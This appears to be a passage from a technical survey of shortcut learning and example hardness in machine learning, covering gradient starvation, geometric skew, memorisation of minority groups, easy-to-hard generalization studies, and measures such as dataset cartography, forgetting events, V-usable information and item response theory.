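In this framework, more data does not always help, because it can lead a learner to adopt complex, unreliable cues that a smaller dataset would not have justified. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks followed the predicted sequence of features on a partly synthetic benchmark.

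### How one feature starves another

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues developed this into a theory of why a network may never learn a useful feature. Once the network can classify an example using one feature, that example provides almost no gradient for learning the others.

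Their illustration is a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, its loss is close to zero, so learning chess would barely reduce it. They consider the failure to learn chess a bigger problem than the use of the arrows.

The chess book contains no minority examples. If the worked example had none either, the shortcut would agree with the label every time, and the weights of the shortcut and the reliable feature would always grow in the ratio 1 to 0.3. The shortcut would then contribute about 11 times as much to the score as the reliable feature, and more training would not change that. The model would get every example with a reversed shortcut wrong.

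Pezeshki and colleagues state the idea formally for two features. Let s₁ and s₂ be their strengths in the training data, and z₂* the trained network's response to the second. If s₁ is greater than s₂ and the features are coupled, then

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Strengthening the stronger feature therefore reduces how much the network learns about the weaker one. The proof covers very wide networks that behave almost like linear models, and it assumes two labels and only slight coupling.

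They also tested the idea where these assumptions don't hold, using points arranged in two interlocking crescents. A small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could barely separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, common forms of regularization and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

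Their experiment with coloured handwritten digits is weaker evidence for starvation. Standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data but only 23.7% on a test that reversed the link between colour and label. But the researchers had given a quarter of the images wrong labels, so shape predicted the label only 75% of the time, while colour did so 80% or 90% of the time. A model that maximised accuracy on such data would also have relied on colour.

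Their results on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, avoid this problem because hair colour is visible in the picture. A network trained to recognise blond hair scored 94.6% on average but 40.4% on its worst group. The rarest group, blond men, made up less than 1% of the training set.

*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models. A model can often predict the next word from a familiar phrase, the topic or the style. Its loss falls as soon as it learns one of these cues, even if it has not learned the reasoning in the text. The paper therefore treats a low or steadily falling loss as a sign that an example contains easy features. This is only a rough guide, because the loss can also be low when the model has learned the reasoning.

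### When the reliable feature needs larger weights

In the worked example, very long training should lead to the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. This classifier uses only the reliable feature, with a weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Nagarajan and colleagues noticed this for similar data and asked why max-margin classifiers trained on real images still rely on shortcuts, even when the object's shape determines the label.

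They explain it with what they call geometric skew. In handwritten digits, they found that a classifier using only reliable features needed larger weights to separate a larger number of examples. It can therefore be cheaper to let the shortcut handle the majority and use the reliable features only to correct the minority. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the minority alone, divided by the size needed to separate all the examples. If the shortcut feature has size 1, its weight satisfies

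$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

The shortcut weight is at least 0.6 when r is 0.04, but at most about 0.11 when r is 0.9. A stronger correlation leaves fewer minority examples, which lowers r and makes the classifier rely more on the shortcut.

Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that the weights have to grow because larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples. If so, hard examples are part of the reason models rely on shortcuts, since a shortcut lets the model fit the hard examples in the majority with smaller weights.

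### Memorising the minority

A model can also fit minority examples by memorising details that have nothing to do with the label. Suppose each example in the worked model also has its own pattern of noise. A shortcut weight of 1 gives majority examples a margin of 1 and minority examples a margin of −1, so memorising has to add 2 to each minority margin to bring it up to 1. The reliable feature alone needs a squared weight of 11.1, so using the shortcut and memorising its exceptions gives a smaller sum of squared weights if the memorising adds less than 10.1.

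Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found a similar pattern in overparameterized models, which have more than enough parameters to fit every training example. They gave the minority groups extra weight in training and varied the size of the model. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit the whole training set had errors above 60%, despite better average accuracy.

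In simulations with equal numbers of majority and minority examples, overparameterization no longer hurt performance on the worst-performing group. This supports the explanation that training a large model favours the solution that requires the least memorising. The theory assumes that the shortcut is much less noisy than the reliable feature, so a model that used only the reliable feature would have to memorise examples from every group.

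These results seem to conflict with the finding that larger pre-trained models do better on HANS. The difference may depend on what the extra parameters do. In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues kept a pre-trained image network fixed and enlarged only the classifier on top of it. This gave the classifier more room to memorise but no better description of the pictures. A larger RoBERTa has also learned more about language, which may make the reliable features easier to use. Sagawa and colleagues used only images and synthetic data, and their models did badly on the worst group at any size when trained without the extra weighting.

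Puli and colleagues argue that a model can favour the shortcut without being overparameterized. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs: a shortcut of size 10 that was right 90% of the time, a feature of size 1 that was always right, and 298 inputs of noise. The classifier fitted all the training data but scored below 40% on data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. It was still no better than chance after 50,000 epochs.

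The model fitted the minority examples, on which the shortcut fails, using their noise. With d noise inputs, a weight pattern built from the minority's noise raises the minority's margins in proportion to d, but disturbs other margins only in proportion to √d. With enough noise inputs, the model can therefore memorise the minority without getting the majority wrong. The minority's gradients then shrink too, and nothing pushes the model towards the reliable feature.

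Puli and colleagues attribute the preference for shortcuts to cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as margins grow and does not require them to be equal. In their example, a model that does not memorise noise could give all examples equal margins only by using the reliable feature. Four loss functions that discourage very large margins raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%.

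This improvement suggests that the loss function contributes to shortcut learning in text as well, although each result averages only two runs. The improvement does not show that cross-entropy is the main cause. The theory assumes that a reliable feature perfectly determines the label, which is doubtful for toxicity because people often disagree about it.

Pezeshki and colleagues had already proposed one of these loss functions, but they said it worked by reducing starvation. Puli and colleagues reply that the loss still works in their linear example, even though an assumption behind that explanation fails there. The loss's success therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that there is no single mechanism, even in the simplest tasks.

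### Can a strong shortcut help?

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, report a case in which a stronger shortcut led to better generalization. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models, to decide whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest integer was odd or even. They counted a run as successful if the model at some point got every example right on a test where the shortcut always gave the wrong answer.

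| Model | Shortcut right in 50% of training examples | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 10 of 30 runs | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0 of 30 runs | 13 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The two-layer models seem to have learned the shortcut first and then the real rule, driven by the minority's gradients once the majority's had shrunk. At 90%, the minority's gradient in the one-layer models ended up 8.8 times as large as the majority's, close to the 9 to 1 ratio at which the two groups would cancel out, as they do at the peak in the worked example. In the two-layer models, the ratio averaged 16.8.

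Chou and Hoang acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. A second layer also did not help in one of their four main tasks, where a one-layer model did best. With stronger regularization, 21 of 30 two-layer models passed the test at some point, but 15 of them later went back to the shortcut.

This result is weak evidence against balancing data in general. In balanced data, the shortcut is right half the time, so it carries no information. The two-layer models failed on this data because they could not learn to add five numbers and check whether the total was odd. On an easier version with integers from 0 to 10, the same design succeeded in all ten runs with balanced data.

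## How do models do as examples get harder?

A model can fail on an example because the example is too hard, even if the model takes no shortcut. Ye and colleagues studied this in question rewriting, where a system has to rewrite a question from a conversation so that it makes sense on its own. One of their dialogues is about the politician Benigno Aquino III and his years in the Senate. Someone asks "When was he elected?", and the correct rewrite is "When was Benigno Aquino III elected to Senate?" Later they ask "Are there any other interesting aspects about this article?", and the rewrite has to add "aside from political affiliation or when Benigno was elected". A system can produce most of the first rewrite by working out who "he" is, but for the second it needs to know what the whole conversation has covered.

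### How they measured hardness

Ye and colleagues scored each question q by comparing it with its human-written rewrite q′:

$$z = \mathrm{BLEU}(q, q')$$

BLEU is a standard measure of how many runs of one to four words two texts share. Let pₙ be the share of n-word runs in the question that also occur in the rewrite, c the length of the question and r the length of the rewrite. Then

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

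A question with a low z has to change a lot, so it counts as hard. In CANARD, one of their two datasets, replacing pronouns with names is enough to rewrite about 20% of the questions, so they made those replacements before calculating z. The first example then becomes "When was Benigno Aquino III elected?" Counting the question mark as a word, it shares all 7 of its single words with the rewrite, 5 of its 6 pairs, 4 of its 5 triples and 3 of its 4 runs of four. The geometric mean of those fractions is 0.84, and the penalty for being shorter than the nine-word rewrite is 0.75, so z is 0.75 × 0.84, or 0.63.

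CANARD has 40,527 questions. Those with z below 0.2 are hard, those with z of at least 0.5 are easy, and the rest form a middle class. Each class holds about a third of the questions. The other dataset, QRECC, has 79,952 questions, and its easy class starts at 0.4. The systems' own rewrites also get a BLEU score from 0 to 100.

| Dataset and model | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANARD, LSTM | 26.3 | 50.8 | 79.4 |
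| CANARD, BART | 39.4 | 53.7 | 66.3 |
| QRECC, BART with adapters | 45.4 | 60.6 | 78.5 |

BART is a pre-trained model, and the LSTM is an older kind of network with a mechanism for copying words from the conversation. Both models did much worse on hard questions, but the LSTM did better than BART on easy ones. The number of hard questions in the test therefore determines which model looks better overall.

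### Is the fall from easy to hard real?

Part of the gap in scores between hard and easy questions comes from using BLEU both to sort the questions and to score the answers. The sorting score, z, is also the score a system would get for returning the question with only its pronouns changed. When Ye and colleagues divided CANARD questions into equal thirds, z averaged 16 in the hardest third and 90 in the easiest, on a scale of 0 to 100, while BART scored 40 and 66. BART therefore beat this minimal rewriting by 24 points on the hardest questions but fell 24 points short of it on the easiest. For example, it turned "Did Robert Fripp win any awards?" into "Did Robert Fripp win any awards for his music?" and lost points for a harmless addition.

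A question's class also depends on how the annotator happened to phrase the rewrite. Apparently the same question, about "other interesting aspects" of an article, appears among both the hard and the easy examples. In the easy case the annotator added only "aside from Brown collaborating", and in the hard case a long clause about two of Ezio Pinza's opera roles.

Question length is a check that doesn't depend on the rewrite. BART scored 38.9 on the shortest third of the questions (about five words on average) and 63.3 on the longest third (ten words). Short questions tend to leave more out, though longer ones also give a system more words to copy. But in PAWS, models did worse on longer sentences, so the relation between length and hardness varies by task.

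To find out what the questions in each class had in common, one annotator identified six common rewriting rules in the training data, and another marked which applied to 50 test questions from each class. Most easy questions only needed a pronoun replaced with a name. Medium and hard questions more often needed an added phrase (as in "what happened in 1998?", which doesn't say to whom), an explanation of "other" or "else", or a fuller noun phrase. Hard questions were more likely than medium ones to need "why?" or "what happened?" expanded, or "that" replaced with a whole statement.

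This supports the idea that a low z is associated with having to find more information in the conversation. But the annotators recorded what had to change and did not rate how difficult they found it. Only one person labelled each question, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators.

### Combining a model for each level

Ye and colleagues then trained a separate model for each class. To save computation, they left BART's parameters fixed and trained only adapters, small networks inserted between its layers. The table shows how each version did on each class.

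| Version | CANARD hard | Medium | Easy | Mean | QRECC hard | Medium | Easy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all questions | 39.2 | 53.1 | 66.0 | 52.8 | 45.4 | 60.6 | 78.5 | 61.5 |
| Hard only | 41.3 | 46.4 | 55.2 | 47.7 | 49.5 | 53.1 | 67.3 | 56.7 |
| Medium only | 34.4 | 54.7 | 63.0 | 50.7 | 43.2 | 61.8 | 76.6 | 60.5 |
| Easy only | 27.4 | 55.6 | 73.6 | 52.2 | 37.6 | 63.2 | 82.8 | 61.2 |
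| Right model for each question | 41.3 | 54.7 | 73.6 | 56.6 | 49.5 | 61.8 | 82.8 | 64.7 |
| Weighted by a classifier | 34.6 | 56.1 | 69.1 | 53.2 | 43.8 | 62.1 | 79.7 | 61.9 |
| Distilled into one model | 38.3 | 54.2 | 67.6 | 53.4 | 45.0 | 61.4 | 79.9 | 62.1 |

Each specialised model beat the general one on its own class of questions. Sending every question to the right specialised model would add three to four points on average, but this requires knowing z, which nobody can calculate without the correct rewrite.

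They tried two ways around this. In one, a classifier estimates the class from the question and the conversation, and uses its estimates to weight the three models' outputs. It gave the three models nearly equal weights on hard questions, which suggests that it could not recognise them. The other method is distillation, which trains a single new model to imitate the specialists. For each training question, the loss is

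$$L = (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{imitate}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{rewrite}}$$

The first term falls as the new model's word probabilities get closer to those of the specialist for that question's class. The second is the ordinary loss on the human rewrite, and γ sets the balance between the two (0.5 for CANARD and 0.9 for QRECC). Training uses the true classes, but the finished model runs without them.

Distillation raised the mean by about 0.6 points on both datasets, a small but statistically significant gain. On CANARD, ordinary fine-tuning of all of BART's parameters reached 53.1, only 0.2 points below the distilled model. The 0.6-point gain came entirely from easy and medium questions. On hard ones, the distilled model scored lower than the general model, by 0.9 points on CANARD and 0.4 on QRECC. The gap between easy and hard questions therefore widened, although Ye and colleagues describe their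 aim as robustness to questions of varying hardness. If we treat BLEU as a simple average and divide the other questions equally between medium and easy, the distilled model would lose its advantage on CANARD once about 60% of the questions were hard.

### Uneven performance and distribution shift

The hard, medium and easy questions all come from the same two datasets as the training data. A model trained and tested on all three classes is therefore being tested ID, and its scores show uneven performance within one distribution. They are relevant to distribution shift only if a new test contains a different share of hard questions. If 70% of the questions were hard, 15% medium and 15% easy, the fine-tuned BART's average on CANARD would fall from 53.1 to about 45.6. Ye and colleagues did not run such a test, or train a model on one dataset and test it on the other.

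Their specialised models do face a shift, though. The CANARD model trained only on easy questions scored 73.6 on easy questions and 27.4 on hard ones, a difference of 46 points. Training on hard questions instead raised the hard score to 41.3. About 14 of the 46 points therefore come from training on easy questions rather than hard ones, and the other 32 remain even when the training and test questions are equally hard. On QRECC, the corresponding figures are 12 and 33 points. Some of the larger part arises because BLEU rewards copying, but the comparison shows why a low score on hard examples is not, by itself, evidence of poor generalization.

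Ye, Ding and colleagues (2023), a group that includes some of the same researchers, tested question-answering models on misspelt or otherwise corrupted text, other languages and other domains in *Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation*. They mention hard samples and dataset bias as robustness issues outside their focus, citing the 2022 rewriting paper for one and Tu and colleagues for the other. Their results therefore don't show how much either matters, or whether the two are really separate.

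### Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked whether a model needs hard training examples at all. People often can't label hard examples reliably, so it would be useful if easy ones worked as well. They compared three versions of a model on the same hard test questions: one trained on easy examples, one trained on hard examples, and one given no examples. From the three accuracies they calculated the supervision gap recovered,

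$$\mathrm{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 57% after easy training and 60% after hard training, the SGR is 7/10, or 70%.

Their main experiments used Llama-2-70b, a large language model from 2023, and four datasets: school science questions (ARC), high school and college science and mathematics questions (from MMLU), trivia that requires combining several facts (StrategyQA), and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They measured hardness by school grade, expert rating, the number of reasoning steps and several other features. "Training" mostly meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which does not change the model's parameters.

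The SGR was between 70% and 100% in the main comparisons. The estimate for ARC is fairly precise when hardness means school grade (96%, plus or minus 10 points), but the estimates for MMLU (97%, plus or minus 59 points) and StrategyQA (72%, plus or minus 93 points) are not. The effect of easy examples on the hard test questions was not statistically significant at the 5% level for either MMLU or StrategyQA.

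Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell as questions got harder on nearly every measure they tried. This can happen even when the SGR is high, because the SGR only compares different training data on the same hard questions. If it is close to 100%, replacing easy training examples with hard ones would not help much, and most of the fall from easy to hard comes from the questions themselves. The pattern was the same in the question rewriting results, where training at the wrong level accounted for less than a third of the drop.

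They suggest that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has from pre-training, and don't claim that the examples teach new skills. Learning the answer format doesn't seem to explain the result, because trivially simple examples in the same format usually worked less well than the best real ones. Their explanation gives no reason to expect the model to succeed on problems whose solution it never learned. They also couldn't rule out that some test questions were in the pre-training data.

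Training on easy examples worked less well when the test questions were much harder. On college questions, the SGR was 97% after training on high school examples, 74% after eighth-grade examples and 57% after third-grade examples. The eighth- and third-grade examples came from ARC, so the dataset changes in this comparison as well as the difficulty.

### Less favourable results from 2025

Kordi and colleagues used a finer scale of difficulty and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They sorted the questions in each of six datasets by how hard they were for other language models, then divided them into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine.

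Models usually improved most on difficulty bins close to the one they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of expert knowledge, training on the easiest questions helped with other easy questions but much less with those in the harder half. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made models worse on easy ones than they had been before fine-tuning. On ARC, however, training on any one bin made little difference to performance on the others, and on GSM8K the Qwen models generalized moderately while the Llama models mostly did not generalize.

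Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated generalization because they compared only two or three levels of difficulty and relied on human ideas of difficulty, which correlate weakly with how hard examples are for models. The small number of levels is a plausible reason, since Hase and colleagues also found weaker results across larger gaps in difficulty. The reliance on human ideas of difficulty is less convincing on its own, because Hase and colleagues also obtained a high SGR with a model-based measure.

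The two papers also make different comparisons. Hase and colleagues compare easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compare each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. Kordi and colleagues leave out scores on the training bin itself because the model has already seen those questions, so their results include no exact equivalent of hard training. Both results could hold if fine-tuning on hard questions also brought little improvement.

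The 2025 models had already been trained to follow instructions, so a few examples could improve them less and fine-tuning could damage them more. On MATH, a set of competition problems, fine-tuning on the dataset's own answers or solutions lowered every model's score, and the researchers had to replace them with correct solutions written by language models. A drop from the score before fine-tuning therefore doesn't always mean that a model failed to generalize across difficulty, although damage from fine-tuning alone wouldn't explain why models did best on the difficulty bins next to the one they were trained on.

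If generalization from hard to easy is this limited, a high score on a benchmark of very hard problems doesn't guarantee a high score on easier ones. Kordi and colleagues recommend testing models at many levels of difficulty for this reason.

### Does the training method matter?

The training method seems to affect how well models generalize from easier to harder examples. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 simpler instances of its tasks and tested them on more complex ones, as when a model trained on three-step plans has to make five-step plans. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used, improved performance on the harder instances. The best method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model tries a problem several times and training favours its better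 attempts.

The same methods barely improved performance, and sometimes worsened it, when the test presented a familiar procedure in a different form. These models handled changes in difficulty better than changes in representation.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compared very easy and very hard training problems in on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. The easy problems came from GSM8K, and the hard ones were advanced mathematics problems rated above 8 on a difficulty scale from 1 to 9. Training on either set improved scores substantially, and the final averages differed by less than two points. Models trained on a mixture of difficulties generally did better, but the mixture came from another dataset, so its range of difficulty may not be the only reason.

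Some researchers define greater difficulty as a kind of distribution shift. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), which studies logical deduction, calls problems harder than those in training OOD and measures the generalization gap as average accuracy on in-distribution problems minus average accuracy on OOD problems. But the models were generally less accurate on harder problems even before training on these tasks, so a model that learned nothing from the easy problems would still have a gap, as would one that learned a method equally useful at every level of difficulty. To isolate the effect of training, researchers need to compare the trained model with the untrained one, or with one trained on hard problems.

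### Are the same examples hard in a new dataset?

The weighted-sum calculations above assume that accuracy on each group stays the same when the shares of the groups change. Adila and Kang (2021), in *Understanding Out-of-distribution*, give some reason to doubt this. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI and recorded the probability pᵢ⁽ᵉ⁾ that it gave to the correct label of example i after each epoch e. After E epochs, the example's confidence and variability are

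$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_i^{(e)}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_i^{(e)}-\mu_i\right)^2}$$

An example with high confidence and low variability is easy to learn. One with low confidence and low variability is hard to learn, because the model keeps getting it wrong. An example with high variability is ambiguous.

They calculated the same quantities for test pairs from MNLI and from WNLI, a dataset in which the hypothesis repeats a sentence but replaces an ambiguous pronoun with one of the nouns it might refer to. In the MNLI training data, pairs that contradicted the word-overlap rule remained hard to learn or became ambiguous, as we would expect of minority examples. In WNLI the pattern was reversed, and pairs that fitted the rule stayed hard.

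Adila and Kang also found that, among WNLI's entailment pairs, the model's confidence in the correct label became more closely related to word overlap during training. They take this to mean that models rely more on the shortcut with unfamiliar data. This is hard to reconcile with the reversal, since a model that relied on overlap should find the pairs that fit the rule easy.

The way WNLI is built suggests another explanation. Nearly every pair has high overlap, whatever its label, so overlap is a weak predictor of the label. A model that answered "not entailment" for most of these pairs would get the entailments wrong, so pairs that fit the overlap rule would look hard even though the model wasn't using the rule. Adila and Kang used a single random seed, call their evidence preliminary, and acknowledge that another factor could explain the link between overlap and confidence.

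## Are hard examples a separate cause from dataset bias?

A model can get an example wrong because the example contradicts a shortcut, needs more complex processing, contains something rare, or has a wrong or disputed label. Dataset bias explains only the first of these, as with the pair about the actor and the judge, which misleads a model that relies on word overlap.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams et al., 2019) contains examples that are hard for other reasons. One premise is a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model answered "neutral", probably because the entailment requires an extra step of reasoning. Another premise reports the assassination of a journalist, and the hypothesis is that someone "laid waste to" him. The model missed this entailment too, and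 the person who wrote the hypothesis suspected that the model had not learned the phrase, which is rare in this sense.

One example in WinoGrande, a dataset in which a model chooses the name that fits a blank, is mislabeled. It contrasts Amy's neat handwriting with Cynthia's sloppy handwriting and asks which of them was careless. The label is Amy, but Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, judge that it should be Cynthia. Other labels are debatable. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does.

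These causes need different remedies. More counterexamples should help a model that relies on a shortcut, and more text containing a rare phrase should help a model that has not learned that phrase. A problem that is too complex for one model may require a more capable one. Changing the model cannot fix a wrong label in a test set.

### Measuring hardness during training

Dataset cartography, which Adila and Kang used on WNLI, sorts examples by confidence and variability. These are the mean and standard deviation, across epochs, of the probability the model assigns to the dataset's label, whether or not that label is correct.

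In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) count a forgetting event each time a model gets a training example wrong after getting it right. They call an example forgettable if this happens at least once or if the model never gets the example right.

The table shows both measures for five invented examples from a task with two labels, so the model is right when it gives the correct label a probability above 0.5.

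| Invented example | Probability after epochs 1–5 | Confidence | Variability | Region | Forgettable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the shortcut | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.06 | easy to learn | no |
| Contradicts it, learned late | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | ambiguous | no |
| Contradicts it, learned and lost | 0.40, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80, 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.21 | ambiguous | yes, two events |
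| Too complex for the model | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | hard to learn | yes, never learned |
| Wrong label | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 | hard to learn | yes, never learned |

For the example learned late, the probabilities add up to 2.5, so the mean is 0.50. The squared distances from the mean are 0.16, 0.09, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.09. Their average is 0.088, and its square root is 0.30.

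The complex example and the mislabelled one have almost the same confidence and variability, so neither measure can separate them. An example's classification also depends on how long training lasts. After two epochs, the example learned late would have a confidence of 0.15 and a variability of 0.05, and would count as hard to learn. In NLI, BERT learns many minority examples only after it has learned the shortcut, so a short training run could class them as hard to learn too.

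Toneva and colleagues found that networks with different designs tend to forget the same examples. Forgetting therefore depends at least partly on the data, but we cannot tell from this finding which property of the data is responsible.

### Usable information, item difficulty and disagreement

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure how much an input helps a given kind of model to predict the label. Encrypting a film review removes none of the information in it, but makes that information useless to an ordinary classifier. To measure usable information, they fine-tune one model, g′, on the inputs and labels, and another, g, on the same labels with empty inputs. For an example with input x and label y, the pointwise V-information (PVI) in bits is

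$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

With three equally common labels, g gives each a probability of 1/3. If g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is 1.58 − 0.15 = 1.43 bits. If g′ gives it only 0.05, the PVI is 1.58 − 4.32 = −2.74 bits, so the model would have done better by ignoring the input. Averaging the PVI over a dataset gives the dataset's V-usable information. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) estimates PVI by prompting a language model instead of fine-tuning one.

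PVI is more useful than confidence for finding shortcuts because researchers can recalculate it for part of the input. On SNLI entailments, the full pair gave BERT-base 1.19 bits on average, and the hypothesis alone gave 0.57. Shuffling the words left 1.13 bits, so BERT hardly needed word order. For a single example, a strongly negative hypothesis-only PVI suggests that the hypothesis's wording points to the wrong label, while a value near zero suggests that the hypothesis gives no useful clue. A mislabeled example can also have a negative PVI, so someone still has to read it.

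Ethayarajh and colleagues also grouped SNLI pairs by the number of words that premise and hypothesis share. Entailments with no shared words had the lowest average PVI, and contradictions with no shared words had the highest. This fits the low-overlap shortcut that Rajaee and colleagues found. It also fits Joshi and colleagues' suggestion that low-overlap entailments require world knowledge, so dataset bias and complexity predict the same result.

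Item response theory, which Kordi and colleagues used to grade questions, also estimates how able each model is. In a standard version, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which measures how strongly success depends on ability. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2.

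Discrimination (a) can help find wrong labels. More able models are more likely to give the true answer and so disagree with a wrong label, which makes the example's discrimination negative. Discrimination will not usually separate examples that are hard because of shortcuts from those that are hard because they are complex, since more able models may do better on both. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that item response theory does not formally relate a dataset's difficulty to the particular model being evaluated. A question that is hard for only one model, because of a shortcut that model uses, could therefore have a low estimated difficulty (b).

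Disagreement between people is better evidence of a disputed label. Five people labelled each pair in SNLI's development set, and Swayamdipta and colleagues found more disagreement on pairs where RoBERTa-large had low confidence. After they accounted for confidence, variability added little information about disagreement. An "ambiguous" pair in cartography is therefore one on which the model's predictions vary during training, and it may be clear to people. Disagreement is not conclusive either, because people also make careless mistakes on difficult examples.

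Ye, Ng and Han compare a question with its rewrite. This measures only how much the text has to change, so it detects none of these differences.

### Hard examples can reduce reliance on shortcuts

If hard examples are often minority examples, training on them should improve OOD scores. Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on different thirds of four datasets and compared the results with those from training on all the data. The table shows OOD accuracy.

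| Training set | OOD test | All data | Random third | Hardest to learn | Most ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge | 86.0% | 85.6% | 87.2% | 87.6% |
| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 61.8% | 60.4% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| MultiNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 65.0% | 64.6% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.9% |

Training on the most ambiguous third of the data beat training on all of it by about two points on each test, and in-distribution accuracy fell by at most one point. The gains are small, and the SNLI and MultiNLI figures are the best of three runs. Adversarial SQuAD contains Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, so the QNLI result is fairly direct evidence that ambiguous examples can weaken a shortcut. NLI Diagnostics covers many kinds of linguistic knowledge, so a model could improve on it without giving up any shortcut.

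Models also need some easy examples. RoBERTa-large did no better than chance when it trained only on the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande. Replacing a tenth of that subset with easy examples was enough for it to learn, and it then scored higher on the in-distribution test than a model trained on a random subset of the same size.

*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* gives more direct evidence that hard examples and minority examples overlap. In MNLI as a whole, 31.5% of contradictions have a negation word such as "not" in the hypothesis, compared with 10.4% of other pairs. Among the pairs that are forgettable for a simple bag-of-words model, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%. Average word overlap is normally higher for entailments, but in this subset it is slightly higher for non-entailments. The method therefore found examples that contradict two known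 shortcuts without needing the shortcuts to be specified in advance.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on the full training set and then again on the forgettable examples alone.

| Task | ID accuracy, before → after | Challenge set | Challenge accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 84.4% → 83.1% | HANS | 62.9% → 70.5% |
| Paraphrase | 90.9% → 89.0% | PAWS, Quora part | 34.5% → 48.8% |
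| Fact checking | 86.1% → 87.1% | FEVER-Symmetric | 57.7% → 61.0% |

FEVER-Symmetric tests whether a fact-checking model uses the evidence or only the wording of the claim. Fine-tuning again on the same number of random MNLI examples raised the HANS score only to 63.6%, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

Some of the gain on HANS comes from a change in how readily the model answers "entailment". BERT already gave true entailments a higher probability of entailment than false ones, but both probabilities were so high that it accepted nearly all of them. After the extra training, the usual threshold of 0.5 separated the two best. The increase of 7.6 points may therefore overstate how much the model learned about grammar.

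The result also depends on which model is used to select the examples. BERT's own forgettable examples raised the HANS score to 68.9%, less than the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples did. A bag-of-words model relies almost entirely on word cues, so its errors are often on examples where those cues are misleading. BERT's errors probably include more examples that are complex or mislabelled.

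Further results suggest that hard examples reduce reliance on a shortcut when they are hard because of that shortcut. Fine-tuning on the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples did not improve accuracy on *Adversarial NLI*, or on the MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. But fine-tuning on a hypothesis-only model's forgettable examples raised accuracy on those MNLI pairs from 76.5% to 78.0%.

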